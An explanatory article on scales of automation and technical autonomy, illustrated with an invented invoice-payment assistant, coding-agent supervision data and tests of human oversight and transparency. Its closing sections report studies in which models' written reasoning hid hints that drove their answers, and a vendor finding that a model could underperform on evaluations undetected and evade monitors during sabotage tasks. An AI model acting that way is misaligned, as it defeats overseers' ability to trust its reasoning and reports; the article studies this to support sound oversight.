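# Levels of automation and the four dimensions of technical autonomy

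## What automation and technical autonomy mean

A level of automation is a step on a scale that describes how a person and a machine share a piece of work. Engineers have drawn up such scales since at least 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published one with ten levels for remotely operated undersea machines. Scales for aircraft cockpits and cars followed. Most scales have a single dimension, from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* (Simmler and Frischknecht, 2020) instead gives any lasting collaboration between people and a machine two scores, one for automation and one for technical autonomy.

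Automation is the transfer to a machine of all or part of a task that a person used to do. The automation score records how much of the joint work the machine has taken over, on a scale of five levels from a machine that only suggests options to one that acts without telling anyone. Technical autonomy is how independently the machine carries out the part that people have assigned to it. The autonomy score also has five levels, from a closed system that anyone can trace and predict to an open one that learns.

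Both scores describe a collaboration with a lasting function, such as diagnosing patients or paying suppliers. Simmler and Frischknecht insist on this because any single act that a machine takes over looks fully automated on its own. For example, a pocket calculator fully automates long division, but it does not take over the accounting.

### A diagnostic program and a self-driving car

The paper's first example is a program that helps a physician diagnose patients. Such programs can differ in automation. One might list possible diagnoses after someone enters the symptoms, while another might settle on one diagnosis and order the medication with no human involved. They can also differ in autonomy. A limited program might use a restricted dataset and clearly defined variables, while a more autonomous one might draw data from networks and other programs and change its behaviour in light of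 earlier diagnoses.

The level of automation and the degree of technical autonomy can be chosen independently. A hospital could use a learning, networked program only to make suggestions to the physician, which would be high autonomy with low automation. It could also let a machine order a drug whenever certain symptoms appear together, following a short table of fixed rules. This would be high automation with low autonomy, because the machine would act alone but anyone who could read the table could predict its actions.

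Simmler and Frischknecht use the self-driving car to show that autonomy can vary while automation stays the same. Every such car is at the top of the automation scale because the machine does all the driving. They describe one kind of car that contains no machine learning and always turns the same information into the same predefined output, and another that learns and exchanges data with other machines. They name no actual vehicle of the first kind, so the example is best read as a thought experiment, and it doesn't show how often equally automated systems differ in autonomy.

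The case for scoring automation and autonomy separately is that they cause different problems. As automation rises, people lose control over what the machine does, and organisations need more precautions, with a greater risk of liability if they neglect them. Greater autonomy makes the machine's actions harder to explain, and makes monitoring both more necessary and more difficult. Earlier scales combined the two. According to Simmler and Frischknecht, a 2013 scale from the American road-safety regulator started at "no automation" and ended at "autonomous", as if autonomy were the highest level of automation. The driving levels published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) avoid this confusion because each level depends on the roles that the driver, the driving system and the rest of the vehicle play in the driving.

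### An invented invoice assistant

In an invented example, a company receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month. An assistant built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce text) reads each invoice, matches it to the purchase order and prepares the payment. A clerk approves the payment before any money leaves the account.

The assistant reads, matches and prepares invoices, and the clerk makes the final decision, so the job description suggests a modest level of automation. It doesn't specify how freely the assistant does its part. To find out, someone would have to check whether people can trace why the assistant matched an invoice to one order rather than another, and whether the same invoice would get the same match tomorrow. They would also have to check whether the assistant learns from the clerk's corrections and whether it can look things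 up outside the company's own files.

If the company dismisses the clerk and lets payments go out automatically, the level of automation rises sharply. The assistant's technical autonomy stays the same because it still reads and matches exactly as it did before. If the company instead keeps the clerk but replaces the language model with an older kind of program, which looks for an order number in a fixed place on the page and accepts only an exact match, technical autonomy drops to the bottom of its scale or close to it. The level of automation doesn't change because the clerk still does the same job.

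### Where the scheme came from

Simmler and Frischknecht began with a literature review, searching the common databases for terms such as "classification" and "taxonomy", and found two parallel bodies of research. Human-factors researchers, who study how people operate machines, had spent decades dividing tasks between operator and computer. They had never agreed on the number of levels of automation. Mica Endsley used four in 1987, while Sheridan and Verplank used ten. Sociologists of technology and computer ethicists had meanwhile been asking when a machine counts as an agent. The sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer, for example, separated the capacity to cause change from the capacity to recognise alternatives, and ranked intentional reasoning above both. In computer ethics, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders treated interaction and adaptability as conditions of agency.

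Four of the scheme's five automation levels come from Endsley's work on cockpits, and the fifth comes from the sociologist Johannes Weyer. The autonomy scale was new in 2020. Its developers found no existing scale that described a machine's independence in completing an assigned task, so they identified the dimensions that recur in the literature and built the levels themselves. Readers therefore have more reason to trust the automation scale than the autonomy scale.

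The first step in the construction was to choose the axes, keeping a parameter only if it significantly shaped the collaboration and brought out differences between the human and the technical side. The second was to divide each axis into levels, adding one wherever the machine gained a new task or capability that changed how people perceive the arrangement or whom they hold responsible. The third was to check the result for clarity and practicability. The tool was intended for managers who must decide whether and how to install a system and lawyers who must work out who is responsible for it, and had to be usable by people with little or no technical training.

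Simmler and Frischknecht base their levels of automation on perception, which is unusual for a technical scale. A machine that acts and then informs a person sits one level below a machine that does the same thing silently, even though the operation may be identical. They separate the two because a person who knows what the machine has done still seems to have a part in the process. This is a sensible guess about how people see machines, but they report no study with users and list whether the levels actually affect perception as a topic for future research. In their view, the number of levels reflects only precision and usability. Their main point is that automation and technical autonomy both come in degrees.

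### The four dimensions of technical autonomy

The autonomy score is based on four dimensions. Transparency is whether a user or observer can trace how the system gets from input to output. Determinism is whether the same input always leads to the same output. Adaptability is whether the system learns from its own experience and changes its later behaviour. Openness is whether the system can take in data, or work with other systems, beyond what its makers fixed in advance.

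A system is more autonomous when it is less transparent and less determined, and when it is more adaptable and more open. Simmler and Frischknecht therefore call the first two dimensions "non-transparency" and "indetermination". They argue that people tend to call a thing autonomous when they cannot trace what it does, and that human control depends on traceable steps and certain outputs. A high score therefore does not imply a better system. A payment program that picks at random which of two equally urgent invoices to pay first becomes less determined, and so more autonomous on that dimension, but no more intelligent.

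*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a paper on managing the risks of general-purpose AI, adapts the scheme into six levels. It labels every level from the third upwards "transparent", where the original has "non-transparent". The paper gives no reason for the change, which looks like a mistake. Anyone who relied on the adapted list would wrongly think that a supervisor can follow a system that rewrites its own components.

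The words "autonomy" and "determined" also have philosophical meanings, which Simmler and Frischknecht reject for machines. For Kant, autonomy is the power to make laws for oneself, and "determined" belongs to old disputes about free will. Simmler and Frischknecht call a system determined if each of its states leads unambiguously to the next.

### Two other meanings of autonomy

Elsewhere, "autonomy" most often refers to the absence of human oversight. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) describes autonomy in AI as the absence of direct, real-time human intervention. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, treats it as the capacity to operate without external guidance. A draft vocabulary for the future-flight industry from BSI (2024), the British standards body, defines it as a characteristic represented by a scale of human oversight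 and control.

The overlap with automation is clearest in *Autonomy*, part of the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory's scheme for describing technologies. Its levels run from "manual" through several ways of sharing a task to "machine only". Simmler and Frischknecht would call that a scale of automation.

Lack of human oversight alone is a weak test of a machine's independence. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the German research institute bidt, gives the examples of fire alarms and airbags, which have long acted without human control but which few people would call autonomous. According to the entry, autonomous systems also handle tasks so complex that developers can no longer explicitly program the behaviour for each situation, or always predict it. This is close to the Swiss authors' second axis.

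*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) uses a more demanding definition, in which a system is autonomous only if it can change its own goal, or the domain it is meant to be used in, and no outsider has to step in, control it or supervise it. To qualify, the hypothetical invoice assistant would have to be able to change its own purpose, for example from paying suppliers to renegotiating their contracts, with nobody outside it directing or checking the change. The standard calls a system that works under external constraint "heteronomous", however opaque or unpredictable the system may be.

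bidt objects that this definition contradicts several others in which people set the goal and the machine only finds its own way there. Simmler and Frischknecht belong with those others, since their whole question concerns an assigned task. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* files the ISO/IEC definition under absence of human oversight, which catches only half of it. A fire alarm runs without oversight and will never change its purpose.

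The two changes to the invented company give different results under each meaning:

| Meaning of "autonomy" | The company removes the clerk's approval | The company keeps the clerk and swaps the language model for fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Independence in doing the assigned part (Simmler and Frischknecht) | Unchanged | Falls |
| Absence of human oversight (BSI, ORNL) | Rises | Unchanged |
| Ability to change its own domain of use or goal (ISO/IEC) | Still not autonomous | Still not autonomous |

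A vendor who advertises an invoice tool as "low autonomy" could mean that a clerk approves every payment, or that the same invoice always produces the same result. A buyer who wants both has to ask about each.

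## Placing a system on the scale of automation

A level of automation describes how people and a machine share a function, so the same software can have different levels in two companies. Before assigning a level, an assessor should write down the shared function, the people involved, and the configuration in use.

The choice of function alone can determine where a system falls on the scale, as with the pocket calculator and the accounting. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US military competition for driverless vehicles. A vehicle that could find its way round the course was fully autonomous at that task, but might have been far from autonomous at going to the store for groceries. The invented invoice assistant is fully automated at matching invoices to purchase orders, but the function that matters to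 the company is paying the right supplier the right amount, and the clerk still has a part in that.

The list of people should separate those who can stop a payment from those who only hear about it. A finance director who only receives a monthly total learns of payments after they are made and cannot approve or veto them.

The configuration includes permissions, spending limits and default settings. Suppose the invented company let the assistant pay invoices under €200 without asking, and 7,000 of its 10,000 monthly invoices fell below that limit. The clerk would then approve only the other 3,000 payments. The company would have two arrangements at different levels, and an average of those levels would describe neither arrangement. Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about software teams in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*.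 In their model, an agent's level depends on the task, the context and the pattern of collaboration, so the same agent can have several levels. Their proposal is conceptual, and they illustrate it with a single tool for analysing software requirements.

### Four stages of the work

One function usually contains several kinds of work. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide a function into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. They designed the model to help engineers decide how much to automate, but the four stages are just as useful for describing an existing system.

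In the invented company, the assistant gathers information by reading the invoice and fetching the purchase order, then analyses it by comparing the two. Nobody checks either result before the next stage begins, so both stages are at or near the top of the scale. The assistant then chooses a payment and shows it to the clerk. The software sends the money only if the clerk agrees, so choosing and acting are at level 2.

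The levels defined by Simmler and Frischknecht fit the last two stages, choosing and acting, best because approvals, vetoes and notices all concern a decision. For gathering and analysing, one can instead ask whether a person checks the result before the next stage uses it. If the company wants a single number for the whole function, it should report the level for choosing and acting, since that is where money leaves the account. It should list the levels of the earlier stages next to that number, because "Level 2" alone would not show that the clerk sees only what the assistant has fetched.

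### The questions that separate the levels

At level 1, the machine offers options, and a person picks one and acts on it. For example, an invoice-processing assistant would list three purchase orders that might match an invoice, and a clerk would choose one and enter the payment by hand.

A system is at level 2 or higher if the machine carries out its proposal once a person agrees. Such a machine has also narrowed the options to the one it ranks best. Simmler and Frischknecht count this narrowing as the increase in automation, because the machine now selects the option even though the person has the final say.

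Levels 2 and 3 differ in what happens if the person does nothing, though their screens might look almost identical. If the clerk is off sick, every payment waits at level 2, while at level 3 every payment goes out unless someone else vetoes it.

**Can a person stop the action before it takes effect?** If nobody can, but the machine reports what it has done, the system is at level 4. If the action is a payment, being able to ask the bank to return the money next week doesn't make the system level 3, because the payment has already happened.

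A system is at level 5 if it doesn't report its actions to anyone unless asked. Writing a log file without sending it to anyone doesn't count as reporting.

The table shows where each level came from and which of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels it most resembles.

| Simmler and Frischknecht's level | Where they took it from | Closest of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels (1978) |
|---|---|---|
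| No equivalent | – | 1: the computer offers no assistance |
| 1. Offers decisions | Endsley (1987) | 2: offers all the options; 3: offers a few; 4: suggests one |
| 2. Executes with human approval | Endsley (1987) | 5: carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 3. Executes if no human vetoes | Endsley (1987) | 6: gives the human a limited time to veto |
| 4. Executes and then informs | Weyer (2006) | 7: acts, then always informs the human |
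| 5. Executes fully automated | Endsley (1987) | 8: informs the human only if asked; 9: informs only if the computer decides to; 10: ignores the human |

Simmler and Frischknecht did not publish a match between their levels and Sheridan and Verplank's ten, so the last column is based on a comparison of the two scales' wording. Two rows are debatable. At Sheridan and Verplank's level 4, the computer narrows the options to one, as at Simmler and Frischknecht's level 2, but leaves the person to act on it. At Sheridan and Verplank's level 8, a clerk could know about every payment or none, depending on how often they ask. Hasan and colleagues did match their levels to the ten, and Sheridan and Verplank's level 6 falls within two of their ranges.

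The ten-level list is a simplification. According to Johnson and colleagues, the 1978 original was a three-page table that listed the human's functions beside the computer's, with arrows showing which depended on which. Most people now know only the short list, which describes the computer's side.

Most scales begin with a manual level. Simmler and Frischknecht left it out because they classify only collaborations between people and machines, which excludes work done entirely by hand. The missing level becomes a problem only when someone scores the four stages separately, because one stage can be entirely manual while a machine does the others. For example, a clerk might type in the details of each invoice before the software looks for a match. The assessor should record the clerk's stage as manual.

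### Stated level and actual level

A system's stated level, given in its design documents, can differ from its actual level, shown by records of use, because people don't always play the part that the designers gave them. Simmler and Frischknecht define each level by the roles of the person and the machine, but offer no test of whether the person performs that role. Which records would test this depends on the stated level.

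At level 2, the relevant records are the share of proposals that people approve and the time they take over each one. A high approval rate doesn't show that clerks are checking payments, because even careful clerks will approve nearly all of them if the assistant is nearly always right. Approval times are more informative, provided the company knows how long a proper check takes. To find out, it could have an experienced clerk check 30 invoices carefully and time each check. If a careful check takes 90 seconds and the usual approval takes 4, clerks are not checking most payments carefully. The company should also compare times for small and large invoices, since clerks might sensibly spend longer on the large ones.

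At level 3, the company needs to know whether people see the proposal while they can still veto it. Suppose the assistant announces each payment and sends it 30 minutes later. If clerks usually open the announcement after two hours, they have no veto in practice, and the actual level is 4. The company can check this by measuring the share of announcements that someone opens before the deadline. The veto also has to work. Johnson and colleagues point out that Sheridan and Verplank describe level 6 as informing the human in time to stop the computer, yet include no "stop" in their table of functions.

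A system classed as level 4 is actually at level 5 if its notices go to a mailbox that nobody opens. Mail software can show how many notices people open and how soon. An assessor can also ask whether a notice has ever led anyone to query or reverse a payment.

Each of these failures makes the actual level higher than the stated one, but the actual level can also be lower. If staff distrust a fully automated payment system and check its payments in a spreadsheet before releasing the money, the actual level is 2, and the system's own records won't show it.

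### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how much the actual level can vary within one product. The company studied Claude Code, its AI agent for writing software, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users must approve each action, which is level 2, but they can also let the agent approve all its own actions.

People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

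The level of an auto-approved session depends on whether the action is taken to be a single command or a whole turn. A single command is at level 4, because the agent carries it out without waiting and the user can at best see it afterwards. A whole turn is closer to level 3, because the user can interrupt before the agent finishes, but only if they are watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. The longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September, although the figure later fell somewhat.

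Anthropic interprets the two trends to mean that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasized how small the second change was, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both readings fit the figures, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than nine in ten turns still ran without interruption. An uninterrupted turn could mean that the user watched and was satisfied, or that the user wasn't watching.

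Users interrupt agents for various reasons, not only to rescue a failing task. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings make beginners more likely to approve each action. Among its own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. This figure tracks change over time rather than comparing levels of experience, but it is a reason not to assume that more practice always brings more intervention.

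The agent can itself lower the level of automation by stopping to ask the user. It made about 35% of its stops to offer a choice between approaches, which is level 1, and 11% to get approval or confirmation before acting, which is level 2. A single session can therefore pass through several levels.

Even when people approve each action, many eventually stop paying close attention to what they are approving, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, but this figure doesn't show how many of the accepted actions a careful user would have refused.

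Anthropic also examined almost a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. It found some kind of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes misidentified them as having human involvement, so the real figures may be lower. They could also be higher, because a customer's staff might review the work later, where Anthropic cannot see them. Anthropic's most detailed findings come from programming, where people can run the code to see whether it works. Nobody can test a payment this way before sending it, so how programmers supervise an agent is weak evidence of how accounts clerks would.

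### The planted-error test

A company cannot tell from approval records how clerks handle wrong payments unless it knows which payments are wrong. It can plant some wrong payments and check whether the clerks approve them.

The invented company's design documents put its invoice assistant at level 2. In one month, the clerks approve 99.6% of its 10,000 proposed payments, taking a median of 4 seconds each, and reject the other 40. That month, an auditor also adds 50 payments with deliberate errors, such as a wrong amount, a duplicate invoice or a changed bank account. The clerks catch 20 and approve 30, which the payment software holds back.

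The clerks caught 40% of the 50 errors in the test. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 28% to 54%. The test is too small to show whether the clerks catch a third of errors or half, but it does rule out that they catch nearly all of them.

The result also gives an estimate of how many wrong payments the company made. If all 40 rejected payments were wrong, and real errors are as hard to spot as the planted ones, then the clerks caught about 40% of the real errors. That means there were about 100 errors, and the company paid about 60 of them. The confidence interval gives a range of roughly 35 to 105 wrong payments made. The approval rate would still have been 99.6% if there had been only 40 errors and the clerks had caught them all.

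The actual level is closest to 3. A clerk still has to click before any money moves, but most payments get only a glance and go through unless something looks wrong, so the click works much like a veto. If the clerks had caught none of the planted errors, their approval would have been a formality and the actual level would have been nearer 4. If they had caught 48, the company could reasonably have kept its stated level of 2. No standard catch rate separates approval from a veto, so the company should choose one before the test to keep the result from influencing the choice.

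Planting fifty errors noticeably increases the number that the clerks would normally see, which might make them more alert than usual. Obvious errors would also make the clerks look better than they are. The auditor should report the catch rate for each type of error separately, because an overall rate of 40% could mean that clerks catch most wrong amounts but never notice a changed bank account, an error that could send the whole payment to a thief.

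### The objection from interdependence

Johnson and colleagues think that levels are the wrong basis for designing teams of people and machines, mainly because of interdependence. People and machines that work together rely on each other for information, warnings and corrections, which a number for the machine's share of the work leaves out.

They also doubt that a higher level always means more autonomy. A computer that only fetches options ranks below one that chooses among them. But if it filters the options first, and the person has no other way to learn what they were, the computer may have more influence over the decision than its level suggests. The invented clerk is in this position. If the assistant fetches the wrong purchase order and the amounts happen to agree, the clerk sees a consistent record and approves a wrong payment.

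They also object to the scale at which the levels are applied. Sheridan and Verplank's original title limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied them to whole teams doing complex work. The same criticism applies to Simmler and Frischknecht, who insist on classifying a lasting function but use levels from Endsley that describe how a person and a machine handle one recommendation. Scoring each stage separately reduces the problem, but Johnson and colleagues argue that this still leaves out how the stages and the people depend on one another. A list of stages also suggests that work happens in sequence, though in most teams people and machines work at the same time.

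An alternative is to list, for each step, what the person needs from the machine and what the machine needs from the person. A person who has to approve an action needs to know the reasoning behind it and how confident the machine is. The list also includes help that is useful but not essential, such as progress reports and warnings about unexpected events. A designer can use the list to see what would be lost if the design changed. For example, if a computer starts selecting actions without waiting for a request, the person can no longer direct the choice or see the other options.

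Sheridan has partly answered the criticism by making more modest claims about the levels. In their 1978 paper, he and Verplank wanted to counter the belief that a system was either automated or not. In his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan responds to the complaint that the levels give designers no guidance by saying they were never meant to. He had already remarked in 2000 that people took the published levels more seriously than he expected.

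The argument resumed in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, which opened with a paper by the engineer David Kaber. He accepted part of the criticism but proposed improving the levels rather than abandoning them. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) summarises his view that researchers need to describe how people respond to each level before they can build detailed frameworks for design. His example was to add such detail to the driving levels published by SAE, the vehicle engineers' association.

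Endsley defended the levels more firmly in her 2018 article in the same journal, "Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design". Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that refining the model of stages and levels could meet some of Kaber's concerns. But Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, questioned whether existing data on human performance could support design decisions in complex workplaces, and asked why their field remained attached to a model of doubtful predictive value.

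Most of this dispute is about whether engineers can use levels to decide what to build. Levels work reasonably well for the easier job of describing an existing system. They show whether a payment needs someone's consent, whether anyone can stop it and whether anyone will hear about it, which is much of what a lawyer or manager needs to know first. The objection is stronger when someone uses a level as evidence that the human part of the system works. Two companies could both report level 2, even if clerks at one see the other possible purchase orders and the reasons for the match, while clerks at the other see only a total and a button. Johnson and colleagues' list would reveal this difference before either company planted any errors.

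## Assessing transparency

Simmler and Frischknecht assess transparency by asking whether "the user and/or observer" can trace how the system gets from input A to output B. The answer depends on whom the assessor asks. A developer of the invented invoice assistant can open its instructions and see which files it fetched for a given invoice. An auditor might have only a log, and the clerk sees a supplier, an amount and a button.

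The words "and/or" leave open how many of these people have to succeed. If one is enough, nearly every system is transparent, because someone at the company that built it can usually trace a good deal, but if all must succeed, hardly any system is. An example from Simmler and Frischknecht suggests that they mainly had the operator in mind. They call a system non-transparent if it weighs several parameters and the operator can't fully trace how much each one counted in a particular case, though a programmer could presumably look up the weights.

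An assessor should record whom the system is or isn't transparent to, for example "transparent to the developer" or "not transparent to the clerk". Which person matters depends on the purpose of the assessment. If the company wants to know whether the clerk's approval gives it any control over payments, it should test the clerk, who has to spot the wrong payments. If a court wants to know why a supplier was paid twice, the auditor matters more. Asking people whether they can trace a system is not enough, since Swiss police users called a tool traceable without knowing its weights.

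### Documents, logs, explanations and tracing

Documentation describes a system only in general, although vendors often call a product transparent because they publish documentation for it. The invoice assistant's documentation might list the data the assistant uses and how often it matched invoices correctly in tests, but a reader couldn't learn from it why the assistant matched a particular invoice to one order rather than another.

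A log of steps records how the assistant handled a particular invoice. It might show that the assistant searched for orders from the same supplier, found three and chose the one from March, but it doesn't show why the assistant chose that one.

An explanation gives a reason, such as "matched on order number and amount". Most clerks would prefer this to a log, but the assistant writes the explanation and may get it wrong. *IEEE P7001*, a 2021 paper by Winfield, Booth and colleagues on a draft transparency standard, reports that the engineers who drafted the standard disagreed about logs and explanations. Readers of a bare log have to work out what happened, while an explanation adds the system's own interpretation, which can introduce bias or errors. The drafters also asked whether a neural network is transparent if someone can inspect every part of it and still not understand how it behaves.

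Simmler and Frischknecht ask whether a person can actually trace the cause of an output. Documentation, logs and explanations may all help, but having them doesn't establish that the person can do it. An assessor can find out how much they help by testing the same person with and without them.

### The tracing test

The test compares what a person thinks decided an output with what actually decided it. In the invented company, an auditor draws 50 recent matches at random and shows each to the clerk, along with whatever the clerk normally has on screen. The clerk names the item on the invoice that they think decided the match, such as the order number, the amount or the delivery date. The auditor then changes only that item and runs the invoice through a copy of the assistant that can't send money. If the assistant now picks a different order, the clerk was right.

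The changed invoice has to be realistic. If the auditor uses an order number that doesn't exist, the assistant may reject the invoice, which shows only that it detects invalid numbers. The number of another open order from the same supplier would be better. The auditor should also run each unchanged invoice several times first, because if the match varies between runs, the clerk could appear right by chance.

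Sometimes either of two items would have been enough to determine the match. If the order number and the amount both point to the same order, changing only the order number leaves the match unchanged, so a clerk who gave the order number as the reason looks wrong. The auditor can find these cases by changing both items together. The company should decide before the test whether naming one of the two counts as a correct answer.

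Suppose the clerk is right on 31 of the 50 decisions, or 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 74%. If changing the order number would have changed the match on 28 of the 50 invoices, someone who knew nothing about the assistant could have scored 56% by answering "order number" every time. That score is well inside the clerk's interval, so the test doesn't show that the clerk can tell one case from another.

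A developer who can see the assistant's instructions and the files it fetched takes the same test and gets 47 of 50 right (94%, with an interval of about 84% to 98%).

### Where to draw the line

Simmler and Frischknecht assess transparency with a yes or a no. They admit that this is a simplification, since a system can be more or less transparent, but accept it to keep the method practical. They don't say how transparent a system must be to get a "yes". They describe a fully transparent system as one in which every step between input and output is specified and visible, as in a simple calculator. If a "yes" requires full transparency, no assistant built on a language model would get one, even with its developer as the observer.

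They probably intended the strict reading, but every such assistant gets the same answer under it. A company that wants to compare two of them needs a pass mark, which it should set before the test. Suppose it chooses 80% and requires the whole confidence interval to lie above that. The developer passes, and the clerk clearly fails because the top of the clerk's interval is 74%. With 50 decisions, a person needs at least 46 correct answers to pass. A score of 40 would be inconclusive, so the auditor would have to test more invoices.

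The pass mark should depend on how much harm a misunderstanding could do. A clerk who is wrong about why the assistant matched a €90 stationery bill does little harm. The company should set a higher mark for large payments and for invoices that change a supplier's bank details.

Even a pass doesn't fully answer the original question. Someone may know that the model based a match on the amount without knowing how it got from the amount to the order. This is often enough for approving payments, since it helps the clerk predict which mistakes the assistant will make, but not for an engineer who has to certify that the assistant can never make a particular mistake.

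### The graded alternative in IEEE 7001

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) standard 7001-2021 replaces a single yes-or-no judgement of transparency with several scales. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels for each group, from minimally acceptable to stringent. In the draft standard, the groups were users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Developers had no scale because they have to supply the information.

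Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of two of the draft scales, as they apply to robots:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's outputs |
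| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that also records high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | A log that also records the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

A higher transparency level means less autonomy on Simmler and Frischknecht's scale. The transparency scales are independent, so a system can reach level 4 for investigators and level 1 for users. An assessment of the possible harms should guide the level required on each scale. Winfield and colleagues imagine a company that designs a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals and aims for level 3 for investigators but only level 2 for users, because the robot does too few things to need a "why" function.

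Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group. Winfield and colleagues warn that a claim of compliance alone would therefore be misleading, and a buyer should ask what level the system reaches for each group.

If the invented assistant had a button that displayed its reasons, it would seem to reach level 3 for users, even though the clerk could trace only 62% of its decisions. The levels depend on whether a function is present, not on whether it works, which the tracing test measures. However, the draft defines transparency as the transfer of "honest" information about causes, which excludes false explanations, so an assessor should check that the reasons are true before awarding the level.

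A "what would you do if…?" function might help the clerk more. With it, the clerk could carry out the auditor's test at any time, by asking which order the assistant would have picked if the amount had been different. The function would have to run the altered invoice through the assistant, because the language model's prediction of its own behaviour would be another explanation that may be wrong.

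### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The invented assistant might write that the order number and amount agree, and then propose an order. This seems to show the clerk how the assistant reached its decision. Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and they have repeatedly found that it may not.

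In a common experiment, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites such studies by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025), in which models often followed the hint without mentioning it. In the 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. Both models came out in early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

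*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) represents reasoning as a path from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer, and sets out three conditions for it to be faithful. The reasoning is sufficient if the chain of thought determines the answer, complete if the chain of thought captures everything in the prompt that matters to the answer, and necessary if changing the chain of thought changes the answer. If a hint affects the answer but never appears in the chain of thought, the reasoning is incomplete.

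Necessity distinguishes real reasoning from a justification that the model adds afterwards. Suppose the assistant always picks the supplier's most recent order and then writes that the order numbers agree. The numbers may agree, which makes the reasoning look convincing. But if someone altered the reasoning, the assistant would still pick the most recent order, because it goes straight from P to A without using the reasoning.

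Faithful reasoning doesn't have to be correct. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for faithfulness, tells its evaluators to accept flawed reasoning if it led to the answer. A clerk can use a faithful record of a mistake to see where the assistant went wrong.

The auditor can apply the tracing test to the assistant's written reasons as well as to the clerk. The auditor changes the factor given as decisive and checks whether the match changes. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes this way of measuring faithfulness. If the assistant's reasons pass on only 30 of the 50 invoices, a clerk who believes them will also score 30.

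*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 papers, by Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx, for the observation that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. To split a 40-line invoice across three orders, the assistant probably has to write down running totals, and the result then depends on them. It can match a single order number without writing anything, so its reasoning about easy invoices deserves less trust. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

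*Lie to Me* (2026) cites similar evidence that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model. A company therefore can't rely on a model's score on exam questions. It has to test the assistant on its own invoices.

A new version of a model can also change the result of a transparency assessment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is roughly how well an observer, often another program, can detect misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought. Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded internal monitors during sabotage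 tasks. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra concealed reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra hides its reasons in ordinary work such as matching invoices. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, so on its evidence a model can become better behaved and harder to monitor at the same time. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought. A company that moves its assistant to a new model should repeat the tracing test, even if the vendor describes the new model as safer.

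### Whether seeing more helps people decide

Accurate information about a system's reasoning is useful only if it improves people's decisions. Human-factors researchers have tested whether it does, mainly in simulated military tasks where a person checks a program's recommendations.

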